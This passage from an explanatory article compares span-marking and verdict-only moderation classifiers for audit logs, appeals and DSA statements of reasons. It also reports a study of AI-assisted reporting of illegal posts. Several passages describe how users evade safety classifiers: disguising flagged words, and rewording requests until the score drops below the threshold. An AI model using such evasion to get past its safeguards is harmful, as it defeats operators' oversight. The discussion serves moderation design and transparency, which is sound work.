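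A marked span would make that editing much easier. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may have to find the cause in someone else's document. But the mark would also show an attacker which words to disguise. Attackers in Anthropic's trial of live blocking already did well knowing only which message had been blocked. An operator could show the span only to its own staff, or show it to users only for low-risk categories, where a successful disguise would do little harm.

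## Audit records, statements of reasons and appeals

Suppose the shop's software blocks the message about the refund and the ex's email, and the customer complains four months later. The employee who handles the complaint did not see the exchange and has to rely on what the software saved, as does an auditor who checks a year of decisions at once.

### Two log entries

The table shows an invented log entry for the message in each format. The shop stores the messages separately from the log and deletes them after 30 days.

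| Field | Entry with a verdict | Entry with spans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Classifier version | verdict-7 | span-7 |
| Result | unsafe: non-violent illegal acts | ACCOUNT, 18 to 37, text masked; INTRUSION, 72 to 110, "read my ex's email without her knowing" |
| Score | 0.83 | ACCOUNT 0.99, INTRUSION 0.83 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action | message blocked | message blocked |

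Both entries include version numbers because the same text can get a different result later. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that one model's moderation of one category varied over time. If an auditor reruns the message and gets a score of 0.40, they can use the version number to check whether the shop has changed its classifier since.

Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Both entries fall short because neither names the rule the question broke. But once the shop has deleted the message, the employee can still compare the words quoted in the span entry with the policy, whereas the verdict entry quotes nothing to compare.

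A record also has to be true, which its format can't guarantee. Brandes rewrote an invented record of a split decision to make it look unanimous, and the false version passed all four automatic checks. In the shop's case, confirming that the software blocked the message requires a log from another system.

### Four audit tasks

An auditor may want to find out whether one harmless word causes many false alarms. Suppose the shop sells garden supplies and customers keep asking how to kill weeds. With the span log, the auditor can take 1,000 blocks that staff later reversed, group them by the quoted words, and see that 240 quote "kill". With the verdict log, the auditor needs the messages themselves, and must compare how often each word occurs in wrongly blocked messages and in those that went through. This takes longer, and it's impossible once the shop has deleted the messages.

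The count of 240 is worth investigating, but it isn't an error rate. Calculating one also requires the number of harmless messages that contained "kill" and went through. The marked word may not have caused the verdict, so the auditor should replace it and run the classifier again. Neither log includes the harmful messages that the classifier missed, so someone has to read a sample of the messages that went through to find them.

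Spans help less in a test for bias against a dialect. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research in which African American users, among other groups, had their content and accounts moderated more often than others. To test a classifier for this bias, an auditor has to compare its false-positive rates across dialects. If the classifier flags 60 of 1,000 harmless messages in African American English and 20 of 1,000 in standard English, the rates are 6 and 2 percent. The comparison requires only verdicts and a sample of messages that people have sorted by dialect and checked for harm.

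Spans might then show which words to look at, but they can also hide the problem, as the mark on "idiot" did in the "finna" post. Replacing a suspect word and comparing the scores works with either format.

A third task is to apply a revised policy to old decisions. Suppose version 3.3 allows parents to check a young child's email. The auditor can search the INTRUSION quotations for phrases such as "my son's email", though the child's age may be elsewhere in the message. With the verdict log, the auditor can narrow the search only to non-violent illegal acts, a much larger group. But if version 3.3 adds a ban, such as one on asking where someone lives, the old spans don't help because the old classifier was not meant to mark such requests. The shop has to run the new classifier on stored messages, whichever format it used before.

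Last, the employee answers the customer's appeal. The span entry lets the employee quote the question about the ex and explain which rule it broke. With only the verdict entry, they can cite just "non-violent illegal acts", and the customer may think that typing a card number was the offence. The customer might also reply that the ex is in hospital and has asked for help with her account. The span can't settle that, but it shows both sides which words are in dispute.

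Some appeals are not about any particular passage. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that warnings to customers who connect their own software to the company's models depend on violations across the whole account, so answering an appeal would require a list of requests.

### The costs of storing spans

A span log collects the most sensitive words from many messages in one searchable file. Without masking, the ACCOUNT entry would contain the card number, and other entries might quote threats or admissions of crimes. The shop can limit who can open the quotations, or store only labels and positions. "ACCOUNT, 18 to 37" shows that the message contained an account number without revealing the number. Anthropic's reports to business customers on suspected misuse leave out the text. But once the shop deletes the message, a position without a quotation is no more useful for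 an appeal than a verdict.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the code. If the log contains a hash of the original message and the customer still has a copy, the employee can compute the copy's hash and check whether it matches the one in the log.

An ordinary hash could reveal the card number, though. A thief might have the hash and the rest of the message, and know the six digits that identify the card's issuer. The last digit can be calculated from the others, so only nine digits are unknown. A computer can try all one billion possibilities in minutes. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this if the shop stores the key elsewhere.

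Positions also shift when software normalises or edits the text. If the shop replaces the card number with "[ACCOUNT]", the rest of the message moves ten characters to the left. Positions 72 to 110 then select "'s email without her knowing?" instead of the full phrase. Removing double spaces can cause the same problem. The log should therefore identify which version of the text its positions refer to, ideally with a hash.

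Telling users exactly which words triggered a flag can help some of them avoid detection. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examines comments by users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some complained that it flagged innocent videos without an explanation or a way to appeal. Many had nevertheless learned that moderation relied on keywords, and users treated the restrictions as puzzles. Withholding explanations therefore did not prevent evasion, though marking the exact words would presumably have made it easier.

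The shop could tell the customer which rule the message broke and which sentence broke it, and give only the auditor the exact span, score and threshold. Customers shouldn't see the score, because someone who sees it after every attempt can keep rewording a request until the score falls below the threshold.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers how online services deal with illegal content and enforce their own terms. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. When such a service restricts a user's content, payments or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to include

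- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where and for how long it applies
- the facts behind the decision, and whether the service used automated means
- the law or contract term, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Article 17 requires the service to give information that is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and that lets the user challenge the decision effectively. It does not require the service to mark or quote the offending passage. But if one sentence in a 3,000-word post breaks a rule, a statement that doesn't identify the sentence arguably falls short, and a service whose classifier marks spans could hardly argue that identifying it was impossible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the standard comes with no benchmark or guidance, so services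 decide for themselves how specific to be.

Under Article 16, anyone can send a hosting service a notice reporting content they consider illegal. Hosting services must make it easy to submit a notice with an explanation, the sender's name and email address (except in some cases of child sexual abuse), and a statement of good faith. The notice should also give the "exact electronic location" of the content, such as its web address, and any further information needed to identify it. On a long page, that could mean quoting the passage, but Article 16 doesn't mention passages or positions within a text.

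Online platforms, which also distribute users' content to the public, have further duties, though most small companies are exempt. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and a platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. A platform that deleted users' content after 30 days would have to rely on its logs to answer many complaints.

Appeals often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts worldwide between January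 and June 2026, and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11 percent) succeeded. People are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so none of these figures is an error rate for all decisions.

Article 17 probably doesn't cover the shop's refusal to answer a private question, because the shop doesn't remove stored content or suspend an account. OpenAI's transparency report for 2024 lists the actions it takes against content that breaks its rules, including closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations and removing forum posts, but it doesn't list refusals by ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise reports under the Act only on certain features of Claude.ai.

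In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027. They add that it is not yet known whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

An AI company that acts against a user may give few details. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify you with details and reasons". Neither that page nor Anthropic's page on warnings and appeals says the company will identify the offending passage.

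### How specific the public statements are

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database "revolutionary" compared with transparency reports or audits, partly because researchers can analyse the raw data. But the database leaves out the moderated content, so an outsider can't check whether a particular passage broke a rule.

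The explanations don't supply the missing information. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8 percent of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. They also cite findings that the written explanations are often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms in one analysis gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), which covers the first 100 days, excludes the free-text fields because they were uninformative for its research questions.

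Brandes examined 25 statements, each from a different platform. The database's form has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, but 18 statements didn't explain this in any free text. On a stricter reading, 24 didn't. The remaining statement named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use, which is about as specific as a marked span. Another platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

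The sample is small, 23 of the 25 statements came from one day, and a language model coded them before Brandes checked its work. The statements that users receive may also be more specific than the public versions. For example, none of the 25 included a way to appeal, but the public form has no field for one, while Article 17 requires the statement sent to the user to include that information. A quoted passage would often contain personal data, so a platform might have to send the quotation to the user and publish only a description of it.

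### Using AI to write reports of illegal content

Someone who sends a notice under Article 16 must explain why the content is illegal, but people often don't know which law applies. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions cases in which reported content broke a different rule from the one the user had selected.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people report illegal posts. The 450 participants, all in Germany, saw an invented social media feed with ten harmless posts and two that were illegal under German law. They had to report the illegal posts, choose the right legal provision and explain their choice. One group of 150 had no AI help. A second saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none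 selected in advance. Each person with AI help got correct help on one illegal post and deliberately wrong help on the other.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments made people much less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be chance or a real loss. Taking the figures at face value, people would choose the right provision more often with the arguments as long as the AI was right less than about 86 percent of the time. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they named a closely related law, such as the one on incitement instead of the one on hate speech.

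Two trained raters found no reliable differences in the written explanations between the three groups, although the paper's abstract warns that a single suggestion can make explanations worse. Better choices did not lead to milder action. When the AI suggested too broad a law, 91.7 percent of people who saw the arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5 percent of those who saw a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

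Sekwenz and colleagues excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI help would increase false reports. All three groups had to mark the legal elements they thought were present and give evidence from the post, so the experiment can't show whether pointing to a passage improves a report. The researchers think these required fields may have improved the explanations in every group.
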